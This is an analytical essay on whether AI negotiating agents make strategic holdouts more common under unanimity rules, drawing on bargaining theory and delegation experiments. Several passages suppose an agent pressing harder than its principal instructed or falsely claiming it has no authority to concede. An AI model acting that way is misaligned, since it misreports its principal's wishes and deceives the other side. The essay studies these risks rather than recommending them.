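# AI negotiating agents and strategic holdouts under unanimity rules

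## Holdouts, unanimity and what an agent might change

Under a unanimity rule, a plan goes ahead only if every party consents. Governments work under one when they negotiate a treaty that all of them must ratify. A company that needs several adjoining plots for a factory works under one in practice, because any owner can refuse to sell. The rule lets each party block a plan that would leave it worse off. But a party can also refuse a plan that would benefit it on the current terms, in the hope that the others will offer more for its consent. A party that does this is called a holdout.

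The theory of holdouts developed around people who bargain for themselves. An AI agent, meaning a system that negotiates, objects or votes for a person (its principal), could make holdouts either less or more common. It might take seconds to find terms that suit everybody, where neighbours would need months of meetings. It might also keep refusing long after its principal would have got tired or embarrassed and signed.

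### Five owners and a developer

Suppose a project is worth 100 to a developer and needs the consent of five landowners. If it went ahead, each owner would lose rent, quiet or other things worth 10 to them in total. That 10 is the owner's reservation value, the least they would accept rather than have no deal. If the talks fail, everyone gets their fallback, which is to keep what they have now. The five reservation values add up to 50, which leaves a surplus of 50. A plan's surplus is its value minus the reservation values of everyone whose consent it needs.

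The developer offers each of the five owners 15, or 75 in all. Each owner would gain 5 and he would gain 25. Four sign, but the fifth, Ana, refuses and tells him she would sign for 35.

Ana's objection may be sincere. Suppose the example stays the same except that her true cost is 35, because she runs a workshop that cannot operate beside a building site. With a payment of 15, the project would leave her 20 worse off than no deal.

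Or perhaps her cost is 10, like everyone else's, and she would be content with 15. But she has worked out that the developer has 40 left after paying her neighbours and can do nothing without her signature. She therefore acts as a holdout, naming 35 as her price and giving no reason.

She might instead have a cost of 10 and justify her refusal by saying that the dust will ruin her workshop. This is a feigned objection, which a party invents or exaggerates to raise the price of consent. Such an objection can be partly honest. If the dust would really cost her 18, she is right to refuse 15, and only the difference between 18 and 35 is made up.

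The developer sees a refusal at 15 and a demand for 35, whatever Ana's reason. He can afford the demand, since four payments of 15 and one of 35 total 95. If Ana's workshop is really at stake, the extra money compensates her for a loss. Otherwise it moves another 20 of the surplus from him to her. A developer who pays all such demands teaches owners that refusing earns them an extra 20, but one who treats them all as bluffs will lose deals with owners who meant what they said. Some refusals should also stop the project. If Ana's true cost had been 65, the five owners' costs would have totaled 105, and the project would have destroyed more value than it created.

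Real land disputes involve both sorts of owner. In *Kelo v. City of New London*, the US Supreme Court let a city take homes for a private redevelopment. Lehavi and Licht, writing about the fight over that case, note that some owners object on ideological or environmental grounds while others want money.

If one of Ana's neighbours also demands 35, the two demands and the three payments of 15 come to 115, and the project fails, although all six people would have gained from the original offer. This is an impasse, a failure to agree on a deal that would have left every party better off. Smaller demands can also cause an impasse if all five owners make them. Five demands of 20 take the whole 100, so the project fails if each owner asks for 21.

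The risk grows quickly with the number of people who must agree. If each of n parties blocks independently with probability h, then all of them consent with probability (1 − h)^n, and the chance that someone blocks is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

If five owners each have a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of a block is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. Doubling each owner's chance of refusing to 20 per cent would raise the chance of a block to about 67 per cent.

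This arithmetic is the same whatever the owners' reasons for refusing. Shavell's *Eminent Domain versus Government Purchase of Land* (2010) models a government that has to buy land without knowing how much the owners value it. In that model, buying by consent became difficult once the land had many owners. Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, cite a harsher result from Mailath and Postlewaite: as the number of sellers grows, the chance of any deal falls towards zero unless somebody coerces the sellers or subsidises the purchase. Even if the buyer removes the incentive to lie by making each owner a single final offer, the buyer still has to offer all of them as much as the most attached owner might conceivably want.

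The formula's weak point is its assumption that refusals are independent. Owners talk to each other, and agents built on the same language model may well react alike. If refusals cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, and it falls to h if all five always make the same choice.

### Harm against the cost of agreeing

The standard explanation for why anyone would choose a rule with this defect comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a decision rule for a group of N people before knowing which side of future decisions he or she will be on. The rule sets how many of the N must agree before the group acts, and the person expects two kinds of cost from it.

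One cost is the harm that other people's decisions will do, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. It is greatest when any single member can order the group to act. In their example, anyone in a town can have their own street repaired at taxpayers' expense, so everyone does, and the town spends far too much on streets. The expected harm falls as more people must agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody consents to being harmed without compensation.

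The other is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises with the number of people who must agree, and rises steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, and for most decisions the number required to agree will be some K less than N. For decisions that could strip people of their property, where the possible harm is very large, Buchanan and Tullock expect a person to insist on something close to unanimity and accept slower decisions.

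The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, goes further and argues that a rational person would want unanimity for everything if agreements cost nothing to reach. For example, a factory's smoke may dirty the neighbours' houses. If the damage is greater than the price of a filter, the neighbours can chip in for the filter and both sides gain, so everybody will sign some version of the plan. If no such payment can be found, the damage was no greater than the price of the filter. On this view, the entire economic case against unanimity rests on the cost of reaching agreement. That is a strong claim, and it is why a technology that changes the cost of bargaining matters here.

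That cost jumps near unanimity because nobody is replaceable. Under majority rule, the others can pass over a voter who asks too much and turn to one who asks for less, but under unanimity each voter has a monopoly on their own consent and can try for the whole gain. Buchanan and Tullock expect bargainers' rewards to be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". The word "apparent" covers Ana's invented dust as well as her real obstinacy. In *The Costs of Decision-Making* they add that each bargainer will hide their true preferences to get more of the surplus, and that larger groups make this worse. A person who refuses to budge bears half the blame for losing the deal in a pair but less in a bigger group, so each member of a bigger group is slower to concede.

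Their practical case is a zoning rule in some American towns that lets the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property block a change of use. Getting consent from the other 80 per cent is far easier than getting it from everyone. A stubborn owner who has been offered some compensation will hesitate to refuse it, for fear that too few neighbours will join the protest. Likewise, if the developer needed only four consents out of five, Ana's demand for 35 would fail. But she would also lose her protection, because the other four could approve the project even if it really were going to close her workshop.

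These chapters contain arguments rather than measurements, and they conflict on one important point. According to the first, agreement among a large group under unanimity is "almost impossible". According to the last, rational parties eventually reach a deal, however many of them there are, but waste time and effort getting there. An agent that lets people haggle with almost no time or effort would make little difference if everybody eventually signs, but it could make a large difference if the projects otherwise never happen.

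### Where everyone must agree

The standard example of a holdout problem is buying up land for a road or a housing scheme. Kominers and Weyl add corporate acquisitions, pools of patents that are all needed for one product, and the management of radio spectrum. Many private contracts raise the same problem, since an agreement among several firms binds only those that sign it. In treaty negotiations, holdouts often bargain for changes to the text rather than for money. Koenig and Slapin (2006) describe how revisions of the European Union's treaties, which need every member state's support, have often led to last-minute negotiation and lowest-common-denominator bargaining.

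Holdouts can occur even when nobody has private information or a taste for brinkmanship. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) shows this with a model in which everyone knows everyone's true costs. A buyer deals with the owners one at a time, each sale is final, and the buyer and each owner split the gain from their deal evenly.

With the five owners, the plots are assumed to be worthless to the developer until he has them all. By the time he reaches the fifth owner, the money he paid the other four is gone whether or not this deal succeeds. The gain from the deal is therefore 90, which is 100 less the owner's 10, and an even split gives her a price of 55. The developer can foresee this, so holding four plots is worth only 45 to him. By the same reasoning, the fourth owner gets 27.50 and the third gets 13.75. That leaves 3.75 to pay the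 first two owners, who need 10 each, so the developer never starts buying.

Under Miceli and Segerson's general condition the buyer goes ahead only if

V ≥ nR + (2^n − 1 − n)(R − v),

where V is the value of the finished project, R each owner's reservation value and v what a single plot is worth to the buyer by itself. With five owners, R at 10 and v at zero, the project would have to be worth 310 before anyone broke ground, against true costs of 50. Much hangs on the finality of the sales. If the developer may cancel earlier purchases when a later one falls through, the problem disappears, and he and the five owners get an equal share of the surplus, about 8.33 each. So a holdout's power depends a good deal on who can still back out and who cannot, which is why commitment tactics, moves that make a position hard to change or make it look that way so that the other side must give in, come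 up so often in this subject.

More bargaining power may not help the people who hold it. In the model in *Collective hold-up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2023), an organiser meets possible supporters one at a time and needs a certain number of them, not necessarily all. If the supporters have all the bargaining power, the last one needed can take everything the organiser stands to gain. The organiser then has nothing to offer anyone earlier, so everyone would rather be last, and the delay reduces the gains. When the organiser's stake is large enough compared with theirs, the supporters would do better if the organiser held all the power. The theorem assumes that people foresee everything, which real negotiators do not, but it means that a tool which improves each person's bargaining position could leave all of them worse off.

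Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar rule for AI itself in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its makers could give it any goal. He argued that it should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, then act where those wishes agree and mostly hold back where they conflict.

Yudkowsky wanted agreement to depend on the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so his proposal is not quite a unanimity rule. A strong, settled preference in 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one in 60 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about, and the developer faces the same asymmetry. The big difference is that the AI would consult people's extrapolated wishes and not their stated objections. Ana's story about the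 dust would gain her nothing, because the AI would already have accurate information about how much the dust would affect her. The proposal assumes an AI that can detect feigned objections, and no negotiating agent now in use can do that. Within days, Yudkowsky had second thoughts and left a note in the text that he would keep these rules in the starting design only if they did not demand "unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could improve on them.

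Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, keeps the core principle that the AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose, but not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, is more relevant to holdouts. It considers a version in which people's representatives bargain, and if they fail to agree, one person drawn at random decides everything. Suppose that 1 per cent of people truly want to make a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, failure to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1 per cent can therefore demand every resource in return for doing no harm, and they are not bluffing. Their power comes entirely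 from the fallback, and they would lose it if failure to agree simply left everyone where they were.

### What an agent might change

The hopeful view of AI agents is that they could make agreement much easier to reach. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows their preferences and can bargain with millions of others at once. A developer's agent would then have to find the price at which every homeowner agrees. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, decision-making costs would fall so far that people could have the protection of unanimity where they now settle for less.

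But bargaining has always taken effort both to find each other and state terms, and to get a bigger share. Agents reduce both kinds of effort. Holding out in person takes up Ana's evenings and loses her the goodwill of four neighbours who are waiting for their 15. An agent spares her the evenings and perhaps some of the awkwardness. People usually do more of something when it becomes easier, and there is no obvious reason why holding out should be an exception. Krier asks what happens when a resident names an absurd price and blocks the deal until it is paid, and he proposes a set of remedies.

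Whether agents will in fact make holdouts worse is a matter for evidence, and no study so far seems to test the whole chain, from a person's instructions to the fate of a plan that needs everyone. Researchers have tested pieces of it, which bear on four separate questions:

- Do people ask for more through an agent? Ana might have her agent demand 35 when she would blush to ask a neighbour for more than 20.
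- Does the agent press harder than its principal told it to? Ana might say that she would like 20 and could live with 12, and the agent might then inform the developer that 20 is her minimum.
- Does pressing harder pay? Accepting 15 is a sure gain of 5 for an owner whose true cost is 10. Demanding 35 brings a gain of 25 if it works and nothing if the project dies, so it has to work more than one time in five to be worth trying.
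- What happens when everyone does it? A demand for 35 can succeed while the other four owners settle for 15. Once a second owner makes the same demand, there is no longer enough money to pay them both.

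## How a delegate who cannot give way changes a unanimous bargain

When Ana demands 35, the developer can hold out for less. Her cost is 10, so she would rather take 15 than lose the deal, and if he knows this he only has to wait. But he would rather pay 35 than lose the project, and if she knows that, she can wait too. Every price between 10 and 40 is better for both of them than no deal, and at any of these prices at least one of them would have settled for something worse, as the other knows. Neither can win by pointing to these facts. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from this kind of stand-off and argues that the advantage goes to whoever has lost the power to concede.

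### Losing the power to concede

In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He could claim that the house is worth only $16,000 to him, but that is false and the seller may not believe it. Instead, he signs an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, he has to accept that price.

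A delegate can make the same commitment without a bet. Suppose a company's directors authorise a buyer to pay at most $16,000 and then cannot meet again for months. However well the seller argues, the buyer has no power to agree to a higher price. Schelling saw the same device in diplomacy. American negotiators who are free to accept any terms may end up conceding, because their partners know that they would rather concede than walk out. If Congress has fixed their position by law and will not sit again in time to change it, their partners have to treat that position as fixed.

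The buyer has to commit first, because if the seller has already bound himself to $19,000, the buyer's bet only ensures that the house goes unsold. Schelling imagines a similar deadlock between two people bargaining by letter, each of whom signs a binding demand before the other's arrives. The other side must also see the commitment and understand it, or the buyer has limited his own options for nothing. Finally, nobody must be able to undo the commitment. The seller in the example could find the third party and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refused, the seller could threaten to sell for $16,000, in which case the bet would pay nothing.

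Ana could meet these conditions by using a lawyer. She instructs the lawyer in writing to sign at 35 or not at all, and sends the developer a copy. Then, a week before the developer's permit expires, she leaves for a month in the mountains. The developer has 40 left after paying her neighbours, so he pays her the 35.

A delegate may also be hard to move because his incentives differ from those of the person he represents. A driver who threatens to sue over a small accident might not follow through, but his insurance company probably would, because it has many later claims to settle and wants people to take its threats seriously.

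Even a commitment by only one side can prevent agreement. Schelling warned that a bargainer might commit to a position that the other side cannot accept. If the developer could pay no more than 30 and the other side did not know this, the lawyer's instructions would block a deal that both sides wanted. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) cites a model by Konrad and Thum in which two parties with private information bargain over a public good, and a commitment by one of them makes agreement less likely.

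### When all five owners try it

To see how commitment tactics affect a group, suppose the developer stops haggling and offers a flat 100 for the whole site. The five owners must agree on how to divide it, and all of them must sign. Their costs still total 50, leaving a surplus of 50 to share. An even split pays each owner 20, a gain of 10.

Now each owner tries to commit to taking the entire surplus, by demanding a price of 60 for herself and leaving 10 for each of the others. Each attempt succeeds with probability q. Otherwise something undoes it, perhaps because her lawyer can still reach her by phone. If no attempt succeeds, the owners split the surplus evenly. If exactly one succeeds, that owner gains 50 and the others sign for prices that only cover their costs. If two or more succeed, the demands cannot all be met and the deal fails.

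Ana does better by trying, whatever her neighbours do. Her attempt makes a difference only if it sticks. If a neighbour's attempt has stuck as well, she destroys a deal that would have given her nothing anyway. If no neighbour's has, her gain rises from 10 to 50. The same reasoning holds for the other four, so all five try. The deal then survives if at most one attempt sticks, which has probability

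(1 − q)^5 + 5q(1 − q)^4.

Each owner has an equal chance of being the lucky one, so each expects to gain 10 times that probability.

| Chance that an attempt sticks | Chance that the deal survives | Expected gain per owner if all five try | Expected gain of one owner who abstains while four try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

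If commitment were impossible, every owner would gain 10 for certain. When owners can commit, each expects less than 10, but an owner who alone gave up commitment would expect even less. The deal is also less likely to survive with more owners. At q = 0.2, it survives 96 per cent of the time with two owners but only 38 per cent with ten.

Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, proved a general version for three or more parties who can try again after a failed round. Under a unanimity rule, it is always an equilibrium for every party to commit fully, meaning that no party can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. They argue that this result supports Buchanan and Tullock's conjecture that decisions take more time and effort to reach when more parties must consent. One recent example of aggressive commitment they mention is the Turkish president's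 public posturing over the applications of Finland and Sweden to join NATO, where every member has a veto.

The problem disappears in their model if the rule requires one fewer consent. If four consents out of five are enough, the others leave out an owner committed to 60. She lowers her demand to just below a neighbour's, the neighbour does the same, and demands keep falling until nobody's commitment exceeds what they could expect without one. Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that European governments that oppose ordinary majority voting might therefore accept an all-but-one rule more readily. However, their model leaves out the harm that a group might do to the excluded member.

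### Smaller demands and second chances

If each owner tries to commit to a gain of 25 instead of the full 50, the deal still goes through when as many as two commitments stick. At q = 0.5 this raises the chance of a deal from 19 to 50 per cent. Ana would not want to go back to demanding 50. That demand would succeed only if all four neighbours' attempts failed, a chance of 1 in 16, whereas a demand for 25 succeeds if no more than one of their attempts sticks, a chance of 5 in 16.

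Demands of 10 each would be safer still, since all five could stick at once, but an owner may gain by demanding more. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, one party drawn at random proposes the division and keeps whatever the uncommitted parties can no longer insist on. Suppose there is a single round, everyone has committed to 10, and Ana is considering a demand of 20. If all four neighbours' commitments stick, her demand is too high and she loses the 10 she would have received. If at least one fails, she gains an extra 10, unless she is the proposer, in which case she would have received it anyway. With five owners, the higher demand is unattractive only if q, the probability that a commitment sticks, is at least 0.82. With ten owners, the threshold is 0.92.

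Commitments that usually hold make a fair agreement possible, because anyone who demands too much will probably face neighbours who cannot give way. When commitments often fail, people are tempted to demand too much, so weak commitments can still do harm.

Vincent Crawford had found something similar for two parties in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), where each side privately knows its own cost of backing down. As Dutta (2011) summarises it in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, if a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Miettinen and Vanberg report a later result from Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), that a small cost of making the commitment can make an impasse considerably more likely. Suppose two people have each committed to half. Either would still get half without a commitment, since the other is asking for no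 more than that, so if committing costs anything, one of them drops it. The other can then demand everything. A small cost therefore removes the reason to make modest commitments, but people still have a reason to make greedy ones.

The five owners do better if they can try again after a failed round. Suppose each failure shrinks the value of a deal by a tenth and old commitments lapse between rounds. At q = 0.5, Miettinen and Vanberg's formula then gives each owner an expected gain of about 7, up from 1.9. Demands also fall, to a gain of about 25, because no owner will sign for less than they could expect by waiting for the next round.

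A modest demand may also weaken the other side's commitment. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), people can commit because conceding carries a penalty, and how firmly they can commit depends on what both sides have demanded. If one side asks for little, the other has little to concede and so finds it harder to stay committed. In that model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately.

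Real people seem to be more moderate than theory predicts, at least in pairs. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One proposed a split and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. Theory predicts that a selfish responder would demand 10 euros, but responders typically committed to about half. When both people could commit at the same time, their commitments clustered even more tightly around half, and in the later rounds almost every pair reached a deal. Pairs playing without commitments still lost a good deal of money to refusals.

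This is encouraging, but two strangers dividing 12 euros have an obvious fair split. Five landowners with different and partly hidden costs may each think fairness entitles them to more than a fifth. The commitments in the experiment also never failed, so nobody could gamble that the other person's would.

### Instructions the other side cannot see

Suppose Ana seals her lawyer's instructions in an envelope, so the developer's offer cannot depend on them. Whatever he offers, she does at least as well by telling the lawyer to accept anything above 10 as by telling the lawyer to refuse anything below 35. The lawyer would accept 35 under either instruction, but would accept 15 only under the softer one. Ana should therefore write the softer instruction, and a developer who works this out will offer her little more than 10. On this reasoning, a secret commitment gains her nothing, and if she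 writes the tougher instruction anyway, she may lose the deal.

In the ordinary version of the same 12-euro experiment, responders also chose a minimum, but proposers did not see it before making their offers. Theory predicted that selfish proposers would take all 12 euros. Showing them the minimum was enough to change the prediction to 10 euros for the responder. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which people bargained through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. Whichever side sent a delegate benefited.

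The argument about the envelope has an exception. If most owners in the district are known to write 35, the developer may offer 35 to all of them and never find out which envelopes contained a lower number. Ana would then profit from her neighbours' reputation for toughness, but only until someone tested it.

Showing the developer a document does not entirely solve the problem either, because she might also have given the lawyer a different one. The developer needs to know what the lawyer will actually do at 15 on the last day.

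### Reluctant delegates and eager ones

Instead of giving a delegate a fixed price, a principal can choose one who dislikes the plan more than she does. Suppose Ana sends her brother, who loves the quiet of the street and would bear a cost of 25 from the project, compared with her 10. He is free to sign anything, but he truly prefers no deal to selling for 24. The five negotiators' costs now total 65, which leaves a surplus of 35, or 7 each if they split it evenly. Her brother therefore gets 32. Since Ana's own cost is only 10, she gains 22, while each of her neighbours gains 7.

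If all five principals copy her and send delegates who feel the cost as 15, each ends up with 20 again, so nobody gains. If all five delegates feel it as 21, their costs total 105 and they reject a project that every principal wanted.

Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, asked when voters would want such reluctant delegates. Researchers following Schelling had argued that a delegate who is content with the status quo gets better terms. Researchers studying legislatures had argued that voters should pick enthusiasts, because whoever assembles a majority looks for the members who require the fewest concessions, and the members left out pay for everyone else's benefits.

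In Harstad's model, whether districts send enthusiastic or reluctant delegates depends on the size of the majority required. Each district picks a delegate before anyone knows exactly what the next project will be worth. A winning coalition then forms, decides on the project, and settles who pays whom. A reluctant delegate pays less if he is in the coalition but is less likely to be in it. When the rule requires only a small majority, districts send enthusiastic delegates because membership is very valuable when a few winners can tax many losers. As the required majority rises, there are fewer losers to tax and most members need compensation anyway, so bargaining power matters more and districts send reluctant delegates.

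Delegation weakens the case for unanimity in the model. If people negotiated for themselves, they would approve a project under unanimity exactly when its benefits exceeded its costs, and under a smaller majority they would approve too many. When they can choose delegates, a high majority requirement leads them to choose reluctant ones who reject good projects, so the best rule requires fewer consents. Harstad thinks this may explain why observers of the European Union find the Council, which typically needs unanimity or a large majority, more attached to the status quo than the Commission and the Parliament, which decide by simple majority. Another possible explanation is that national ministers are more cautious about European projects whatever the voting rule.

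Harstad assumes that everyone can see what kind of delegate each district has sent. People can judge politicians by their speeches and voting records, and they can judge Ana's brother at least by his reputation on the street.

### Does an AI agent meet the conditions?

An AI agent could take the lawyer's role or the brother's. Ana could tell it never to accept less than 35, or to count her peace and quiet at two and a half times its real weight.

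Her agent can submit its demand first, within seconds of the developer's offer. But her neighbours' agents can do the same, and five demands that arrive together are like Schelling's crossed letters. Faster bargaining may not rescue the deal afterwards. Miettinen and Vanberg considered rounds that follow each other ever more quickly while commitments fail at a steady rate. A prompt and fair agreement becomes possible, but an all-out stand-off remains possible and lasts much longer, because four of the five commitments have to fail in the same round. If the agents held one round a second, and each commitment had a 1 per cent chance of failing in each round, the stand-off would last about 20 million rounds on average, or most of a year.

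The harder condition for an agent to meet is that nobody can undo the commitment. Ana can usually change her agent's instructions by typing a sentence, and the developer knows this, so he can ignore the agent and negotiate with her directly. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two bargainers whose commitments wear off at random, and finds that the terms become more equal when commitments wear off faster. An agent that its principal is likely to overrule should therefore get her less than the lawyer did. Ana could imitate the lawyer more closely by using a service that locks her instructions until the developer's deadline has passed, provided that the service would not unlock them early even if she pleaded.

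The developer also normally sees the agent's messages but not its instructions. A language model can write that it has no authority to go below 35 just as easily when this is false as when it is true. Schelling observed that a sophisticated bargainer may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a person who really is obstinate. The developer may reasonably suspect that an agent clever enough to argue with him also understands that getting 15 is better than getting nothing. A crude program with one published price might therefore be more convincing than a brilliant negotiator.

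An agent's provider might supply the credibility that Ana lacks. If one company negotiated for thousands of landowners, developers would learn from experience whether its agents gave way. Like Schelling's insurer, the company would then have a reason to keep them firm. Schelling noted that a party with many other negotiations can plausibly say that a concession to one would mean concessions to all. But a company that earned a commission only on completed sales would want its agents to settle.

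Agents are also good at producing reasons, and reasons can strengthen a commitment. Schelling thought it hard to imagine anyone standing absolutely firm on a wage of $2.07½, but easier if the figure followed from a principle such as a cost-of-living rule. "Ana cannot work in dust" is a firmer position than "Ana wants 35", so a feigned objection can serve as a commitment tactic. But the developer can measure the dust or offer to seal the workshop, and if the reason no longer holds, the demand is harder to sustain.

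Future systems might meet the visibility condition by letting each other read their code. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of work by DiGiovanni and colleagues, acknowledges that this could make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. It also describes a protection, in which each program commits to renegotiate a failed bargain if the other does too. Under certain assumptions, each side has its own reason to adopt such a program. Each party can then guarantee itself at least what it would get from the efficient deal it likes least. This guarantee is valuable to two countries facing a war in which each would lose 50, since either would lose less even by surrendering the disputed territory. It would not help the five owners, because the efficient deal that Ana likes least leaves her with a gain of zero, which is what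 she gets if the talks fail.

The most important difference between agents and lawyers is probably that agents take little money or effort to use. When all five owners try to commit and q is 0.5, trying adds only 1.25 to what each can expect. A lawyer's bill or a few unpleasant evenings would easily outweigh that. If an agent removes the expense and unpleasantness, even an unreliable commitment becomes worth trying, and the table above shows what follows when everyone tries. Clustering would also soften this effect. If the five agents' instructions always held or failed together, the deal would survive half the time at q = 0.5, and an owner would gain nothing by joining four neighbours who were already trying.

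People could use the same rigidity to make deals easier. In Iaryczower and Oliveros's model, an organiser buys consents one at a time, and delay arises because sellers cannot commit themselves in advance. If they could, they would limit what the last seller may demand, which would leave the organiser more to offer the first. Suppose the developer is again buying the plots separately, and all five owners lock their agents to a price of 18 each before he starts. He pays 90 for a project worth 100, and the last owner cannot ask for more.

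## Experiments in which people bargained or reported through a machine

Schelling explained what a delegate makes possible, but it takes experiments to show whether people really bargain harder through one. Psychologists began with human representatives. Klimoski and Ash (1974) and Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984) studied negotiators who had to answer to the people they represented. Such accountability tends to make negotiators slower to concede, since they have to explain any concession afterward. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt also found that accountable negotiators reached better joint deals when the two negotiators expected to work together again.

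Most of these experiments predate language-model agents. In the older experiments, the "agent" was Java code that a student had written or a form that a participant had filled in, and it did exactly what its principal had specified. A program doesn't have to face its principal afterwards, so any toughness had to come from the instructions. The experiments compare people who act for themselves with similar people who act through a machine, so they help answer the first of the four questions, whether people ask for more when something else asks on their behalf.

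### The player with the missing chip

*The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) introduced a board game called Colored Trails. Each of four players has a handful of coloured chips and a piece on a board of coloured squares. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour, so a player who lacks a colour has to get it from another player. Players can promise to swap chips, but the game doesn't enforce their promises. At Bar-Ilan University in Israel, 208 computer science students played 143 games. Other students from the same population, in 23 teams, wrote programs to play the game, and 11 of the programs were usable.

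On one board, a single player could reach the goal without help and also held a chip that the other three needed and could not get from anyone else. That player's position was much like that of the last landowner to sign. Of the people in that position, 81 per cent both gave and received chips. Only 11 per cent stayed out of trading altogether, compared with 81 per cent of the programs.

Lin et al. (2010) say that people were more helpful than the programs they designed. That describes the result more accurately than later researchers' claim that it shows people are more demanding through an agent, because a program that never trades is unhelpful but isn't holding out for a better price. Some of the difference may also be due to bad programming. On the board where every player needed a chip from someone else, four copies of a student program averaged 95 points each, while four people averaged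 161. Grosz and colleagues called the comparison preliminary, and the people who wrote the programs were not the people who played.

To test whether being unhelpful raised an agent's score, they also put one student program in a group with three agents designed to be very cooperative. The student programs outscored their partners only on the board where one player could manage without the others, averaging 198 points against 169. On the board where every player needed help from another, they averaged 151 and their partners 193.

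### Two results that disagree about refusals

Katz and Kraus (2008), in *How Automated Agents Treat Humans and Other Automated Agents*, came closer to testing refusal. In their two-player version of Colored Trails, the participant could reach the goal alone. The other player, a greedy script, needed two of the participant's chips and never gave any in return, despite having seven to spare. Handing over the two chips lowered the participant's own score by 30 points. But each player also received 90 per cent of the other's score, and reaching the goal was worth 200 points, so the participant clearly ended up with more by giving the chips away. Doing so had the unpleasant result that the greedy player finished ahead.

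When students thought they were facing a person, 33 per cent of the 36 who played live gave up the chips, compared with 68 per cent of the 38 who wrote a program to play for them. The groups were small, but the difference is statistically significant. Programming roughly halved the share of costly refusals. The effect appeared only when the opponent was supposedly human. When students knew the opponent was a program, 67 per cent gave up the chips playing live and 57 per cent did so through a program, which is not a significant difference.

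De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, found the opposite. They mostly used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a prize, here 20 lottery tickets, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Since a deal needs both players' consent, this is a unanimity rule for two. Their participants, recruited online in the United States, also played an "impunity" version, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer still keeps his share.

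In their first experiment, the 197 participants gave away an average of 7.22 tickets when they programmed an agent to make the offer and 6.39 when they made it themselves. Programming accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in offers. The proposers were also in the developer's position rather than Ana's, so their offers are little evidence of what she would hold out for.

Participants offered fewer tickets to an agent representing a person (6.34) than to a responder who was supposedly a person (7.27). If developers behave the same way, Ana's agent will start from a worse offer than she would have got herself.

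The next experiment tested how people respond to low offers. Another 198 people faced a proposer, in fact a script, that always offered 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. People who responded live accepted 62 per cent of the time. The others programmed an agent by marking every possible offer from 0 to 20 as acceptable or not before they received one, and their agents accepted 39 per cent of the time. Whether people programmed an agent accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in acceptance, much more than it did for offers. Two further experiments found the same pattern with somewhat smaller differences, one with 300 people in the 2018 paper and one with 145 in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2017), by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch.

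In the last experiment in the 2018 paper, a full negotiation, each of 96 participants was selling a batch of mobile phones and had to agree with a buyer on price, warranty and financing. The best deal was worth 760 points to the seller. The buyer, another script, opened with an offer worth 30 and never went above 160. Sellers who failed to agree earned nothing. Those who negotiated live reached a deal 44 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those who had trained an agent by marking sample offers. The live sellers lowered their demands by 266 points on average, to a final 307, while the agents lowered theirs by 80, to 484.

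| Experiment | What counts as going along with a poor deal | Acting directly | Acting through a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Kraus | Giving two chips to a greedy player, supposedly a person | 33% | 68% |
| De Melo and colleagues, 198 people | Accepting 2 or 3 tickets out of 20 | 62% | 39% |
| De Melo and colleagues, 300 people | The same | 60% | 45% |
| De Melo and colleagues, 145 people | The same | 53% | 37% |
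| De Melo and colleagues, 96 people | Reaching a deal with a stingy buyer | 44% | 23% |

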